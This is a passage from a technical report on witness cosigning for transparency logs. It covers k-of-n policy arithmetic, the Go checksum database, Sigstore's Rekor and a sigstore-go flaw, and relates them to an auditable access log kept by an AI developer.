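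A witness group has to restrict its membership, because an attacker could otherwise join under enough false names to reach the cosigning threshold. Gossip doesn't have this problem, since anyone can compare checkpoints. Syta and colleagues therefore saw cosigning as an addition to gossip.

### How a witness handles a checkpoint

Sigsum's witnesses and many others now share a protocol from C2SP, a community project that publishes cryptographic specifications. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a witness that receives a request goes through these steps:

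1. It looks up the log by name and refuses if the log is not on its list.
2. It checks the operator's signature against the public key it holds for that log.
3. It compares the old size that the operator states with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and returns the size it has, so that the operator can prepare the right proof. For a log that the witness has never cosigned, the size is zero and the proof is empty.
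4. It verifies the consistency proof, saves the new checkpoint and returns a cosignature that includes the time.

A witness that refuses to cosign doesn't have to tell anyone. The specification allows it to keep a request whose consistency proof fails, since the request could be evidence of cheating, but doesn't require it to. A log operator could therefore attempt a fork, be refused and go back to the honest version without anyone else finding out.

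Witnesses do not check who sent a request, only that the operator signed the checkpoint, so a monitor could submit the checkpoint it received to each witness. A monitor that has downloaded every entry can compute the consistency proofs itself. A witness that had signed a different branch would reject the checkpoint, and the monitor would learn that something was wrong.

The companion specification, *tlog cosignature*, defines a cosignature as the witness's assertion that, at the stated time, the largest consistent checkpoint it had seen for this log had this root. Möller (2022) pointed out on the Sigsum mailing list that two cosignatures from the same witness together establish that everything under the smaller checkpoint remains under the larger one.

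A regulator can also use the time in the cosignature to reliably reject old checkpoints, because that time comes from the witness's clock, which the operator does not control. In the four-entry log, an honest witness that has cosigned (4, R4) will never cosign (3, R3) with a later timestamp.

### A phone that cannot compare checkpoints

In a June 2026 post to the Sigsum mailing list, Rasmus Dahlberg, who helped design the router-based gossip scheme, gave an example of cosigning's main advantage. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had the phone and controlled its connections, so the phone could not compare checkpoints with an honest party. Dahlberg wrote that gossip would not have been good enough, but that witness cosigning defends against this kind of attack.

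Suppose the phone had accepted only updates that came with a cosigned proof of logging. It could have checked the proof offline, because the update would have included the cosignatures and the phone would already have had the witnesses' public keys. To install the special software, Apple would have needed enough witnesses to cosign a checkpoint that covered it. Those witnesses would then have refused to cosign any version of the log that omitted it, so monitors could have seen that the update existed. Apple could still have installed the software, but doing so secretly would have been much harder.

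The gate in front of an AI model would be in a similar position. It would probably run on the developer's network, so the developer would decide which machines it could contact. The developer could deliver the witnesses' cosignatures to the gate but could not forge them.

This protection fails if the developer can change the gate's list of witnesses. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, explains that Sigsum's tools let users refer to a policy by name, and that some policies are built in. If the computer's policy directory contains a file with the same name as a built-in policy, the tools use the file. An administrator could therefore replace every witness by adding one file, without changing the command that users type.

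### Counting the signatures on two versions

In another post to the Sigsum list, Möller worked out how many dishonest witnesses a k-of-n policy can tolerate. Suppose f of the n witnesses are dishonest, and the operator wants two parties with the same policy to accept different versions of the log. Dishonest witnesses will sign both versions, while each honest witness will sign only one, but the operator can choose which.

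The dishonest witnesses therefore supply 2f signatures and the honest ones supply n − f, which makes n + f in total. The operator needs k signatures on each version, or 2k altogether. If 2k is larger than n + f, there are not enough signatures for both. Otherwise the operator can succeed by dividing the honest witnesses as evenly as possible. A policy therefore blocks a split view exactly when

2k > n + f

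Möller writes the condition as k > n − ⌈m/2⌉, where m is the number of honest witnesses and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The two forms are equivalent, and both match the threshold that Meiklejohn and colleagues found by counting how many witnesses must have signed both versions.

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign anything. That leaves n − f signatures, so they can stall the log when f > n − k.

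Möller's example was a policy of 5-of-8:

| Dishonest witnesses | Honest witnesses | Most even split of signatures | Can the operator fork the log? | Can the dishonest witnesses stall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 and 4 | No | No |
| 1 | 7 | 4 and 5 | No | No |
| 2 | 6 | 5 and 5 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 5 | 5 and 6 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 4 | 6 and 6 | Yes | Yes |

A 5-of-8 policy needs at least seven honest witnesses to prevent a split view. It still works if three witnesses refuse to sign, but it can tolerate only one that signs both versions of the log.

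Möller then looked for the smallest k that is safe when only k witnesses are honest. In that case f = n − k, and the condition becomes 2k > 2n − k, or k > 2n/3. His table gives the results for up to ten witnesses, and the last row here adds how many of them can be dishonest without being able to fork or stall the log:

| Witnesses (n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
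| Minimum k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Dishonest witnesses tolerated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With three witnesses, a 2-of-3 policy keeps working if one goes offline, but a single dishonest witness is enough for a fork. A 3-of-3 policy blocks a fork even if two are dishonest, but any one of them can stall the log by refusing to sign or losing power. Tolerating one witness that is either dishonest or offline takes at least four witnesses, with a 3-of-4 policy, so a regulator and two auditors would need a fourth.

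A policy with five or six witnesses requires more signatures on every checkpoint than one with four, but it tolerates no more dishonest witnesses. Adding a seventh witness increases the number it can tolerate.

### Asking more of monitors than of users

The calculation assumes that users and monitors apply the same policy, but a monitor can apply a stricter one because it can wait hours for a slow witness, whereas a user wants an answer immediately.

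In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda describes a log whose users accept 3 of 10 cosignatures. He writes that to prevent split views, monitors must periodically receive cosignatures from at least eight of the ten witness operators. If users require a signatures and monitors require b, from n witnesses of which f are dishonest, the policy blocks a split view between them when a + b > n + f. Three plus eight is 11, which exceeds 10 + f only if no witness is dishonest. To tolerate one dishonest witness, monitors would need nine signatures. Requiring all ten would tolerate only two, because three dishonest witnesses could satisfy a user by themselves.

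The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* mentions two ways monitors could get the extra cosignatures, without settling on either. Logs could collect them in the background and serve them to monitors, or witnesses could coordinate with monitors directly.

The worst case occurs when users and monitors trust entirely different witnesses. Möller observed in 2022 that the log could then show the two sets of witnesses completely different trees without anyone noticing. An AI developer could create this situation without meaning to, by appointing one auditor to cosign checkpoints for the gate and another to cosign those that the regulator reads.

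Möller also suggested that witnesses could stay anonymous until the log had committed to a checkpoint, so the operator would not know which version to show to whom. In the C2SP protocol, by contrast, the operator contacts each witness at a known address, so it always knows who is asking for a consistent history.

### Fifteen devices from one team

In January 2025, Sigsum's developers discussed how many signatures to require from a set of small devices called Armored Witnesses. TrustFabric, a Google team that also develops certificate logs, had designed the devices to replace an earlier network of volunteers who ran OmniWitness on their own machines. TrustFabric had found it difficult to keep the volunteers' software and lists of logs up to date.

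According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, custodians had installed 15 of the new devices. The hardware and software designs are open. Each device verifies its software from the first stage of start-up, and a public log records new firmware versions. Outsiders can rebuild the firmware from source to check that it matches.

Dahlberg (2025) suggested a majority policy requiring signatures from 8 of 15 devices. Möller replied that an attacker who compromised the log and just one device could then create a split view. Seven honest devices would sign one version, the other seven would sign the second, and the compromised device would sign both, giving each version the required eight signatures.

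Dahlberg answered that he had proposed the policy for users and that monitors should behave differently. If monitors required all 15 signatures, for example, the attacker would need to compromise eight devices. But a single broken device would then leave the monitors without a complete set.

Möller still considered 8-of-15 a reasonable starting point. He wrote that the easiest way to attack the devices might be to compromise their software updates, and that an attacker who could do that might take over all 15 as easily as one. A higher threshold would not help against this attack.

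Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 15 devices independently has a 1% chance of being compromised. Under an 8-of-15 policy, an attacker needs only one compromised device to create a fork, and the chance of having at least one is about 14%. Under 11-of-15, the minimum from Möller's formula, a fork requires seven compromised devices, and the chance of that is less than one in ten billion. Now suppose that the devices never fail separately, but there is a 1% chance that a malicious update reaches all of them. The chance of a fork is then 1% under both policies, and it would still be 1% if users required all 15 signatures.

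The number of independent witnesses therefore depends on the threat. Fifteen devices in different places count as 15 against a power cut or a custodian who tampers with the hardware, but as one against a bad update. Transparency.dev uses the term "reputational unit" for the organisation whose reputation stands behind a witness, and says TrustFabric is the only one behind the Armored Witness network. The firmware log might help someone trace a malicious update, but possibly only after the devices had signed both versions of a log.

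### Policies with three witnesses

Möller's poster includes a sample policy that accepts signatures from any two of three witnesses. Glasklar Teknik runs one, the VPN company Mullvad runs another, and the third is labeled "filippo-dev". Möller assumes an attacker who controls the log and "a few (not too many)" of the witnesses. By Möller's rule, the sample policy tolerates no dishonest witnesses unless monitors require all three signatures.

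Valsorda's keyserver, an online directory of encryption keys that he built as a demonstration, also has a 2-of-3 policy. Its witnesses belong to TrustFabric, Mullvad and Geomys. Geomys is Valsorda's organisation and runs the keyserver. If it were dishonest, it could show one version of the log to TrustFabric and another to Mullvad and sign both, without corrupting either of them. Requiring signatures from both TrustFabric and Mullvad would prevent this, but then an outage at either would stop the log.

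Sigsum (2025) released its first built-in policy with production logs and witnesses in December 2025. The instructions for verifying releases of age, a file-encryption tool, already use it. Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis run the three witnesses, and the first two also run the policy's two logs. Rudberg acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent and so are not fully independent. Someone who gained control of the parent might be able to control a log and every witness, and then no choice of k would prevent a fork. Rudberg expects later policies to include witnesses that are more independent.

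A policy can at least avoid counting one organisation several times. The format that Sigsum and Valsorda use allows nested groups, so a policy can require signatures from three organisations and let each sign with any one of its machines. The 15 Armored Witnesses could then count as a single witness that rarely goes offline.

This arrangement creates a new problem if an organisation's machines do not share their records. Suppose an auditor runs two witness servers, and the log's operator shows each a different version. Both servers follow the protocol, but the auditor has endorsed both sides of a fork, just as a dishonest auditor would. Valsorda advises giving monitors *all* the cosignatures from eight operators. This would expose the problem, because the second server could not have signed the version that the monitor received. Google's staging witness (a trial version meant to behave much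 like the final one) instead has servers in several regions that use the same database.

### Stolen witness keys

A thief with a witness's signing key can do as much damage as a dishonest witness. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains why this theft would be harder to detect than the theft of a log's key. Anyone can compare a log's commitments with its contents, but witnesses keep no history of the checkpoints they have signed. Syta and colleagues recommended that witnesses publish such a history. If they did, a signature missing from a witness's history would suggest that someone else had its key.

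The Armored Witness protects its signing key with special hardware. The confidential witness, a prototype, tries to provide similar protection in the cloud. It runs on AMD processors that isolate the program from the rest of the machine and produce a signed statement of which software is running. Google's key service holds the signing key and allows only approved software to use it. A program on GitHub regularly publishes the access settings and audit records so that outsiders can check whether anyone else could have used the key.

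Users no longer have to rely entirely on the person who runs the witness, but they now have to rely on AMD, Google and GitHub. That may be a good trade for one witness. If every witness in a policy did the same, though, they would share three new causes of failure.

### The public Witness Network

The Witness Network maintains public lists of logs that participating witnesses load automatically, so a log's operator does not have to find each witness separately. To join, Valsorda created a signing key for his keyserver and submitted an entry to the list of test logs on GitHub. The entry contained the log's public key, a limit of 1,440 requests a day (one a minute) and a contact address. A handful of witnesses then added the log, and he chose three for his policy. Getting their signatures delays each new checkpoint by less than a second.

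Google, IPng Networks and Geomys publish details of the witnesses they run. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes two witnesses, and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes one.

| Operator | Witnesses running | Production witness | How often it updates its list of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Development and staging | In preparation | Several times a day |
| IPng Networks | Testing and staging | Under construction, with no launch date | Every 3 minutes (testing) or 17 minutes (staging) |
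| Geomys | Staging | None announced | Every 15 minutes |

The difference between staging and production affects security as well as reliability. Google warns that it may reset its development witness without notice. After a reset, a witness has no record of what it signed, so it will accept whichever branch of a fork it receives first. For that one request, it is as useful to an attacker as a dishonest witness. Google says it will not reset its staging witness without a good reason.

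Geomys runs the latest development version of its software on its staging witness and expects bugs. The witness keeps its keys in software on an encrypted disk and shares a machine with Geomys's production certificate logs. An attacker who broke into that machine might gain control of several logs and a witness at once.

The operators are separate organisations, but the same bug could affect both IPng and Google, because IPng runs OmniWitness and Google runs a related program. Geomys uses its own software, Sunlight.

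Capacity does not seem to be the main obstacle to a larger network. IPng has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. It has committed to supporting both its witnesses until December 2029, but only on a best-effort basis. Google invites operators who need guaranteed service levels to contact it.

If a developer asked these witnesses to cosign an access log, each would learn the log's size at every checkpoint and could infer roughly how often people used the model.

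## The Go checksum database

Developers use the go command to download and build software written in Google's Go language. On each developer's computer, the command stores the last checkpoint it accepted and checks later ones against it. It does not require cosignatures.

The checksum database is a public log of Go modules, which are versioned packages of source code. Each record contains a module's name and version, a hash of all its files, and a hash of the short file that lists its dependencies. Cox and Valsorda (2019) designed the database to ensure that everyone who downloads a given version gets the same code, but it does not establish that the code is safe.

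Go projects already kept such hashes in a file called go.sum, so a later download of the same version had to match the first. But the go command accepted the first download without checking it against a known hash. The database works as a single go.sum file covering every public module. The Go team at Google runs it. According to the Go project, the go command has used it by default since version 1.13. If someone requests a version that is not yet in the log, the server tries to fetch and record it before replying.

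### What the go command checks

The go command contacts the database only when it needs a hash that is not in go.sum, usually because a developer has added or updated a module. The client code from Go (2019) then works in this order:

1. It fetches the record, its position in the log and a checkpoint.
2. It verifies the checkpoint's signature with the one public key it holds for the database.
3. It checks that this checkpoint and the stored one belong to the same history. If the new one is larger, it replaces the stored one.
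4. It verifies that the record is in the log that its latest checkpoint describes.

The go command then compares the recorded hash with the hash of the code it downloaded. If the hashes differ or the database can't supply a record, the command stops, so an attacker can't get around the check by blocking the connection. Developers can exempt private modules or turn the check off.

This requirement is stricter than that of browsers, which accept a promise to log a certificate. It is practical because a developer adding a module can wait a moment while the server logs it.

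The go command also computes the proofs itself, from blocks of hashes called tiles. Cox (2019), in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, estimated that a typical proof in a log of 100 million records would take about 24 kilobytes of tiles. Tiles make it harder for a dishonest server to single out a victim, because a request for a complete tile doesn't reveal the size of the checkpoint that the computer holds. A request for a consistency proof includes that size, so the server could give its victim only even-sized logs and everyone else odd-sized ones, then recognise the victim by its requests.

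### A fork that the stored checkpoint exposes

Suppose record 900 of a 1,000-record log contains the genuine hash for version 1.4 of a payments module. An attacker who controls the database wants one developer to install a doctored copy. The attacker must also control the download source, or the developer will download the genuine code, which won't match the doctored record. By default, both the records and the code come from Google, because the Go team also runs the server from which the go command downloads modules, according to The Go Blog.

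The developer's computer holds an honest checkpoint, (1000, R1000). The attacker changes record 900 and sends a checkpoint for 1,005 records. The go command computes the root of the new log's first 1,000 records from the log's tiles. The result differs from R1000, so the command stops before installing anything.

The attacker can get past this check by keeping the first 1,000 records unchanged and adding a second record for version 1.4 at position 1,001. The resulting log extends the stored checkpoint, so the go command accepts it and stores (1001, R1001*). A stored checkpoint from the honest log therefore doesn't prevent a fork that begins after it.

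It does make the fork hard to maintain. Everyone else's log has a different record at position 1,001. If the developer's computer ever receives an honest checkpoint of that size or larger, the go command will find that the roots for the first 1,001 records conflict. The attacker therefore has to serve the false log to this computer forever, and to no one else.

When the go command finds a conflict, it prints both signed checkpoints and the hashes that prove they are inconsistent. Chuat and colleagues had a problem with browser gossip because a dishonest operator could refuse to supply the proof needed to check whether two checkpoints were consistent. The go command avoids this problem because it already has the necessary tiles, so its evidence remains valid even if the server goes offline.

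### A fork that it misses

Now suppose the developer has just bought a laptop. With no checkpoint stored, the code in Go (2019) treats the laptop's history as an empty log, which any other log extends. This is called trust on first use. The attacker can change record 900 itself, and every check will pass. The laptop then stores the false checkpoint and compares all later ones with it, so the go command will never raise an alarm unless the attacker makes a mistake.

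A build server that starts each job with an empty disk is always in this position. According to *main.go*, Debian's copy of the source code for a demonstration checker, the checker cannot detect forks because it saves nothing between runs.

The go.sum file may still expose the attack. Developers normally share it with their project, so if a colleague downloads version 1.4 from an honest source, its hash won't match the one in the file and the go command will report an error. This check happens during ordinary work, so neither developer has to think about split views.

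The stored checkpoint is also only a file on the developer's computer. Cox and Valsorda made the usual command for clearing downloaded modules leave it in place, but other programs can delete it. One of Go's test scripts connects the go command to a false database and then to the true one, which sets off the alarm. The script then deletes the stored checkpoint and the downloaded modules, and the next lookup succeeds. A doctored module could delete the same files once the developer ran it. The attacker could then stop serving the false log, and the computer would hold no checkpoint that conflicted with the true log.

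### Three flaws in the checks

In 2026 Go's developers fixed three flaws that let an attacker bypass the log without forking it. According to Go's description of one fix, a malicious proxy (a server that passes on modules and database records) could send a corrupted module with a valid record for a different module, because the go command did not check that the record contained a hash for the module it had requested.

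*Vulnerabilities in golang.org/x/mod* (Go Security team, 2026) describes the other two. A malicious proxy could forge up to two tiles to make a false record appear to be in the log. A malicious database, working with a proxy, could supply hashes that were not in the log. In both cases, nobody could have detected the malicious module by examining the log.

Cosignatures would not have helped, because the log itself could have been working correctly. Having many users would not have helped either, because every computer with the same faulty code would have accepted the false module. Valsorda found the forged-tile flaw, and a researcher called Mundur reported the other two.

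### Who reads the whole log

Go's monitors look for false records, duplicate versions and modules published without their authors' knowledge.

Google's *Auditor / Cloner for SumDB*, or sumdbaudit, is a set of tools for auditing the Go checksum database. It copies the database's log, rebuilds the tree, and checks that the log has only grown and that no module version appears twice. It doesn't compare the recorded hashes with the code in the modules' own repositories. When the log had about 1.5 million records, copying it took around four minutes on a workstation or ten on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer.

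The tools include a small witness that other computers can use to check whether their checkpoints are consistent with its copy. Google warns that it is suitable only where users already trust the person running it, such as in a household or an organisation. A positive result means that the user and the witness are on the same side of any fork, but that could be the wrong side.

Source Spotter is an independent service that checks the Go checksum database for conflicting checkpoints and for versions with more than one hash. Andrew Ayer has run it since 2020, according to his post *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (agwa.name, 2025). He does not work for Google and had previously caught several certificate logs misbehaving.

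Source Spotter also checks whether some of the database's records are correct. The database includes hashes for the Go toolchain, the programs that turn source code into software. Source Spotter builds each toolchain from source and compares its hash with the recorded one. By October 2025, it had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains released since Go 1.21.0.

Ayer noticed that Google could defeat this check by sending doctored source code only to Source Spotter, so he publishes hashes of the source code he receives. At a conference that month, Valsorda also sent him a list of the versions in his own copy of Go's repository so Ayer could compare them.

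Developers can also compare checkpoints with Source Spotter. Its *Checksum Database Auditor* provides a one-line command that uploads the checkpoint stored on a developer's computer. The service returns "consistent", "inconsistent" or "pending", and publishes any inconsistent checkpoint as evidence. The upload doesn't reveal which modules the developer uses.

In the laptop example, this command would expose the fork if the developer ran it before the attacker's code could interfere, but the go command does not run it automatically. As of 15 February 2026, Source Spotter had verified all 50,138,204 records in the log and listed no inconsistent checkpoints or duplicate records. This is good evidence about the log Source Spotter sees, but not about the log shown to computers that have never sent Source Spotter a checkpoint.

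Meiklejohn and colleagues objected that gossip systems often require users to trust auditors blindly. A user who simply accepts Source Spotter's answer of "consistent" is trusting an auditor in this way. But Source Spotter also publishes the latest checkpoint it has seen, so a user can download the tiles and check consistency without relying on Ayer's answer.

Valsorda also mentions the service gopherwatch, which, like Source Spotter, can email authors when new versions of their modules appear. Such services need to read the names in the log. During the public discussion of the design, Michael Jones suggested recording only hashes of the names and versions, so that the database would reveal nothing about private code. Valsorda, writing as FiloSottile (2018) in *proposal*, replied that auditors needed the names to warn authors about fake modules, and that outsiders could guess most of the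 hashed names anyway. An access log with hidden user names would have the same problem.

Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) concludes that users don't need to trust Go's log, because independent parties continuously check it. This is reasonable for records that everyone can see. Detecting a fork shown to a single computer also requires somebody to compare that computer's checkpoint with another, and the default software does not ensure that this happens.

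### Cosignatures that the go command does not use

Outside witnesses can cosign the database's checkpoints without Google changing anything. pkg.go.dev's *Witness* (2025) includes a component that fetches Go's checkpoints and passes them to a witness. transparency-dev's *The GCP OmniWitness* explains how witnesses can send their cosigned checkpoints to servers that distribute them. That this software exists doesn't show how many witnesses cosign Go's log.

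The go command accepts a checkpoint signed only by the database, without any of these cosignatures. If it also required signatures from two of three honest witnesses that had followed the true log, the new laptop would reject the false branch at its first lookup.

Cox and Valsorda considered having three or five organisations run independent servers that would each sign module hashes. The go command would accept a hash if a majority agreed. They rejected this design because it was expensive and because an attacker who secretly compromised a majority of the servers could still deceive selected victims undetected. They decided that one log, with opportunities to compare checkpoints, offered most of the benefit.

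Those objections are much weaker against witnesses, which are cheap to run and leave the log available for monitors to read.

Cox and Valsorda envisioned using proxies for these comparisons. If a company's proxy relays database records, the server has more trouble telling the company's users apart. The go command could also ask a second organisation's proxy for the latest checkpoint and check that it was consistent with the stored one. They sketched a command for this with a placeholder name.

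Valsorda later took a harder line in the 2024 slides *Modern Transparency Logs*, writing that "Local consistency and gossip don't work to protect against system compromise" and presenting witness cosigning as the answer. Local consistency is the go command's comparison with its own stored checkpoint. That comparison may come too late, as with the doctored module that deletes the checkpoint.

There seems to be no public proposal to make the go command require cosignatures. Esra-Al (2024) proposed a different check in *cmd/go*, which Go's developers have accepted. It would let authors compare their own code with the database, which would help them find a false record, but only in the version of the log they received. Valsorda described the check in 2026 as still in development.

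### Many stored checkpoints and few auditors

The number of Go developers' computers, probably in the millions, makes a widespread fork very risky for an attacker. Suppose an attacker mistakenly sends the wrong version of the log in one lookup out of 100. The chance of at least one mistake is about 63% with one victim who makes 100 lookups, and more than 99.9% with ten such victims. Any of these mistakes could cause the go command to print proof of the fork.

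The protection is much weaker for a single victim who rarely adds modules, and weaker still if the victim's computer keeps no history. The other computers help only if something connects them to the victim, such as a shared go.sum file, a proxy or an upload to Source Spotter. Having many computers also isn't enough to expose a false record that everyone receives. Go depends on module authors and the few services that read the whole log to detect such a record.

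Anyone can start checking Go's log without permission, as with certific
logs. Ayer had checked it for about five years before he wrote about the toolchain checks.

An access log would have a few appointed auditors but not many independent computers storing its checkpoints. The gate in front of the model would store a checkpoint, but a developer that controlled the gate could delete that checkpoint.

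## Sigstore's Rekor log

The go command compares each new checkpoint with the last one it accepted. Software that verifies a Sigstore signature offline has only the checkpoint that came with the signature, so it cannot make this comparison.

Sigstore is an open-source project that lets developers sign software without keeping a long-term signing key. Its certificate authority, Fulcio, issues short-lived certificates, and its public log, Rekor, records signatures.

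### What Rekor records

Suppose Alice wants to sign a new release of her program. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes the usual procedure:

1. Alice logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and her computer sends Fulcio a newly generated public key.
2. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the key to her identity, and records the certificate in a separate log.
3. Her computer signs the release and sends Rekor the signature, the certificate and the release's hash.
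4. Rekor returns a signed entry timestamp, which promises that the entry is in the log and gives the time.

Alice's computer can then discard the private key. Her certificate soon expires, so anyone who checks the release a year later needs the timestamp to know that she signed it while the certificate was valid.

Sigstore's *Security model* calls the entry a "single-party attestation" that some data existed before a certain time. The entry doesn't establish that the program is safe or that Alice herself logged in. A thief who logs in as Alice will produce a normal entry, but Alice can find it if she or a service acting for her reads the log.

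### What a verifier checks offline

The signing tool saves its evidence in a bundle, a small file shipped with the release. Bob, who wants to install the program, checks the signature against the certificate. He also checks that Fulcio issued the certificate to Alice, that the certificate appears in Fulcio's log, and that the timestamp falls within the certificate's validity period. In the *Threat Model*, Bob then asks Rekor for an inclusion proof. If he is offline, he has only Rekor's promise, much like a browser with an SCT.

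The current bundle format fills this gap by requiring a checkpoint. *CPython Sigstore bundles migrated to include checkpoints* describes a script that added checkpoints to the bundles for existing Python releases without re-signing the releases. Bob can use the entry, inclusion proof and checkpoint in the bundle to verify offline that the entry is in a log that Rekor signed, even when Rekor is down. Sigstore aims for 99.5% availability for the public log, which allows about 44 hours of outages a year.

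But Bob can't use the bundle to check whether Alice sees the same log. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, Rekor's Go library handles this check separately. One function verifies an entry's inclusion proof, timestamp and checkpoint, and another verifies that a checkpoint is consistent with a newly fetched one, which requires a connection.

Suppose a thief uses Alice's account to sign a doctored release and has also stolen Rekor's signing key. The thief can build a second version of the log that includes the doctored release, sign a checkpoint for it, and put the checkpoint and the inclusion proof in Bob's bundle. Bob's checks pass, but Alice doesn't find the release in the public version of Rekor.

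Alice might still find the thief's certificate in Fulcio's log, so the thief would have to compromise that log too. But Sigstore runs both logs, so a single break-in might compromise both.

### How the first version guarded against forks

The first version of Rekor relied on monitors to detect a fork after it occurred. Sigstore's *Threat Model* assumes that several monitors read the whole log and gossip with each other, and that an attacker can avoid detection only by compromising all of them.

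That assumption is more optimistic than the arrangements Sigstore describes elsewhere. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* names one outside organisation, Purdue University, that checks whether the log is append-only. Sigstore plans to add a gossip protocol "if there's demand". The OmniWitness volunteers also watched Sigstore's log, according to Transparency.dev, but in the *Threat Model* Bob does not check for a cosignature.

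Even with perfect gossip between them, monitors would miss the fork if nobody compared the checkpoint in Bob's bundle with theirs. But the bundle preserves the evidence. If Bob passes the release to colleagues, each copy of the bundle contains the false checkpoint, and anyone with a copy could use it to expose the fork years later.

The *Threat Model* also has monitors report problems to Sigstore's administrators, who verify each report before acting. This is sensible if an outsider has broken into Rekor, but not if the administrators are cheating. An access log's auditors would need to report to someone other than the AI developer.

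In March 2022, Sigsum (2022) noted that Rekor had no published threat model. Sigsum was already designing its own log to remain secure if an attacker controlled the log and some of its witnesses.

### What Rekor v2 changed

Rekor v2 became generally available in October 2025. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version stores the log as tiles, like the Go checksum database, and no longer issues signed timestamps. It adds new entries to the tree in batches, then returns an inclusion proof. Sigstore told client developers to expect a new checkpoint about every two seconds. Signers can wait that long, so Rekor doesn't need to issue a promise of inclusion in place of a proof.

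In Rekor's first version, an attacker who controlled the log could change a timestamp to make an expired certificate appear valid. Timestamps now come from a separate timestamp authority. Sigstore also runs a public timestamp authority, so the separation adds an independent party only if users choose an authority run by someone else.

Tiles make the log much faster to read. *Rekor v2 Signing* explains why AICR, an NVIDIA software project, moved to v2. Its developers wanted to find any signature that used the project's identity without their knowledge. They couldn't search v1 for that kind of identity, so they would have had to read every entry, but their scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Reading v2 is about 100 times faster, so one worker can keep up.

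Smaller projects can use rekor-monitor, a free tool that looks for unexpected uses of an identity. Trail of Bits, which added support for Rekor v2, gives the example of a Python package maintainer who would get a notification if someone used their GitHub repository's identity to publish a package.

Sigstore also intends to start a new v2 log each year and freeze the old one. This limits how much a monitor has to read, but no consistency proof can connect two separate trees. A checkpoint from the 2025 log therefore can't expose a fork in the 2026 log, and any witnesses would have to start over each year.

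### Whether anyone cosigns the public log

Sigstore has promised cosigning since it announced the trial version of v2. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* listed built-in witnessing as a major change, marked "To be implemented". When v2 became generally available, Sigstore wrote that witnessing would come "soon". It told client developers that future cosignatures might add a few seconds to each request.

The server software gained the feature the next month. Sigstore's *Releases* lists "Enable log witnessing" among the changes in version 2.0.1, dated 10 November. Someone running Rekor v2 can therefore collect cosignatures, but the entry doesn't show that Sigstore does so for its public log.

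None of these documents names a witness for the public log, sets a k-of-n policy or tells clients to reject a checkpoint without cosignatures. NVIDIA describes witnessing as part of v2 but doesn't name any witnesses. The documents therefore don't establish that anyone cosigns the public v2 log, and they give no sign that ordinary clients require cosignatures.

Most signatures go to the older log, v1. In 2026, Sigstore dropped its plan to make v2 the default and said the public service would keep using v1 "for the foreseeable future". It wanted to avoid disrupting users twice, because moving to quantum-resistant signatures will also require client changes. The main Sigstore clients can verify v2 entries, but signers have to opt in to create them.

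If Sigstore introduces a cosigning requirement, it will matter who can change the list of witnesses. Clients currently get the keys for Sigstore's services through The Update Framework, a system for distributing and replacing keys. Five people from different companies and universities hold Sigstore's root keys, and under Sigstore's recommended arrangement, any three can approve new ones. If clients got the witness list through the same system, three dishonest keyholders could replace both the log's key and every witness.

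Quantum computers pose a similar problem, because one advance could break every key of the same type. Hayden-IO's *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm* proposes adding a quantum-resistant signature to Rekor's checkpoints, and points out that an attacker with a quantum computer could forge the witnesses' cosignatures as well as the log's signature.

### One log counted as several

Some Sigstore users wanted more protection than a single log could give, so they required entries in several. Until July 2026, a flaw in the software let one dishonest log satisfy that rule.

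The flaw, CVE-2026-49834, was in sigstore-go, a library that other programs use to create and verify Sigstore signatures. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) explains that the library counted valid entries without checking that they came from different logs. Suppose a company trusts logs A and B and requires an entry in each:

| Entries in the bundle | Entries counted | Different logs | Result with the flaw | Correct result |
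|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from A, one from B | 2 | 2 | Accept | Accept |
| Two from A | 2 | 1 | Accept | Reject |

An attacker who controlled log A could add the same false signature at two positions and provide a valid proof for each. Every signature and hash would be correct, and log B would never receive the entry.

The rule for certificate logs had the same flaw. One compromised log could supply several SCTs for a certificate, or the library could count the same log again for each certificate chain it checked.

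The flaw made requiring two logs riskier than trusting one. Suppose each log independently has a 1% chance of being compromised. A company that trusts only one log faces a 1% risk. Requiring both should reduce that to 0.01%, but with the flaw an attacker needs to compromise only one of them, so the risk rises to about 2%.

All versions of sigstore-go before 1.2.0 had the flaw, but it affected only programs that required more than one log. Cosign, Sigstore's own signing tool, was unaffected because it requires only one log. Cosign is no safer, though, because an attacker who controls a log it trusts can attack it without the flaw.

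OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) rates the severity as medium (5.9 out of 10). The first notice, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-57022* (2026) reproduces, told users to upgrade to version 1.1.5. The only workaround it offered was to rely on trusted logs. GitLab now lists 1.2.0 as the first fixed version, so anyone who followed the original advice should check which version they are running.

A k-of-n policy for witnesses would fail in the same way if the software counted signatures without checking that they came from different witnesses. Suppose the gate in front of an AI model requires cosignatures from a regulator and two auditors. If it accepts three signatures from one auditor, the 3-of-3 policy becomes 1-of-3, and the developer needs to capture only that auditor. Tests with three honest witnesses would still pass, so a tester would have to submit the same witness's signature three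 times and confirm that the gate refused it.

Different keys can also belong to one organisation, as with the Armored Witnesses. Sigstore's sample configuration for v2 lists the old and new Rekor logs separately but gives sigstore.dev as the operator of both. A rule that counted them as two independent logs would still depend on one operator.

### Recording checkpoints on Ethereum

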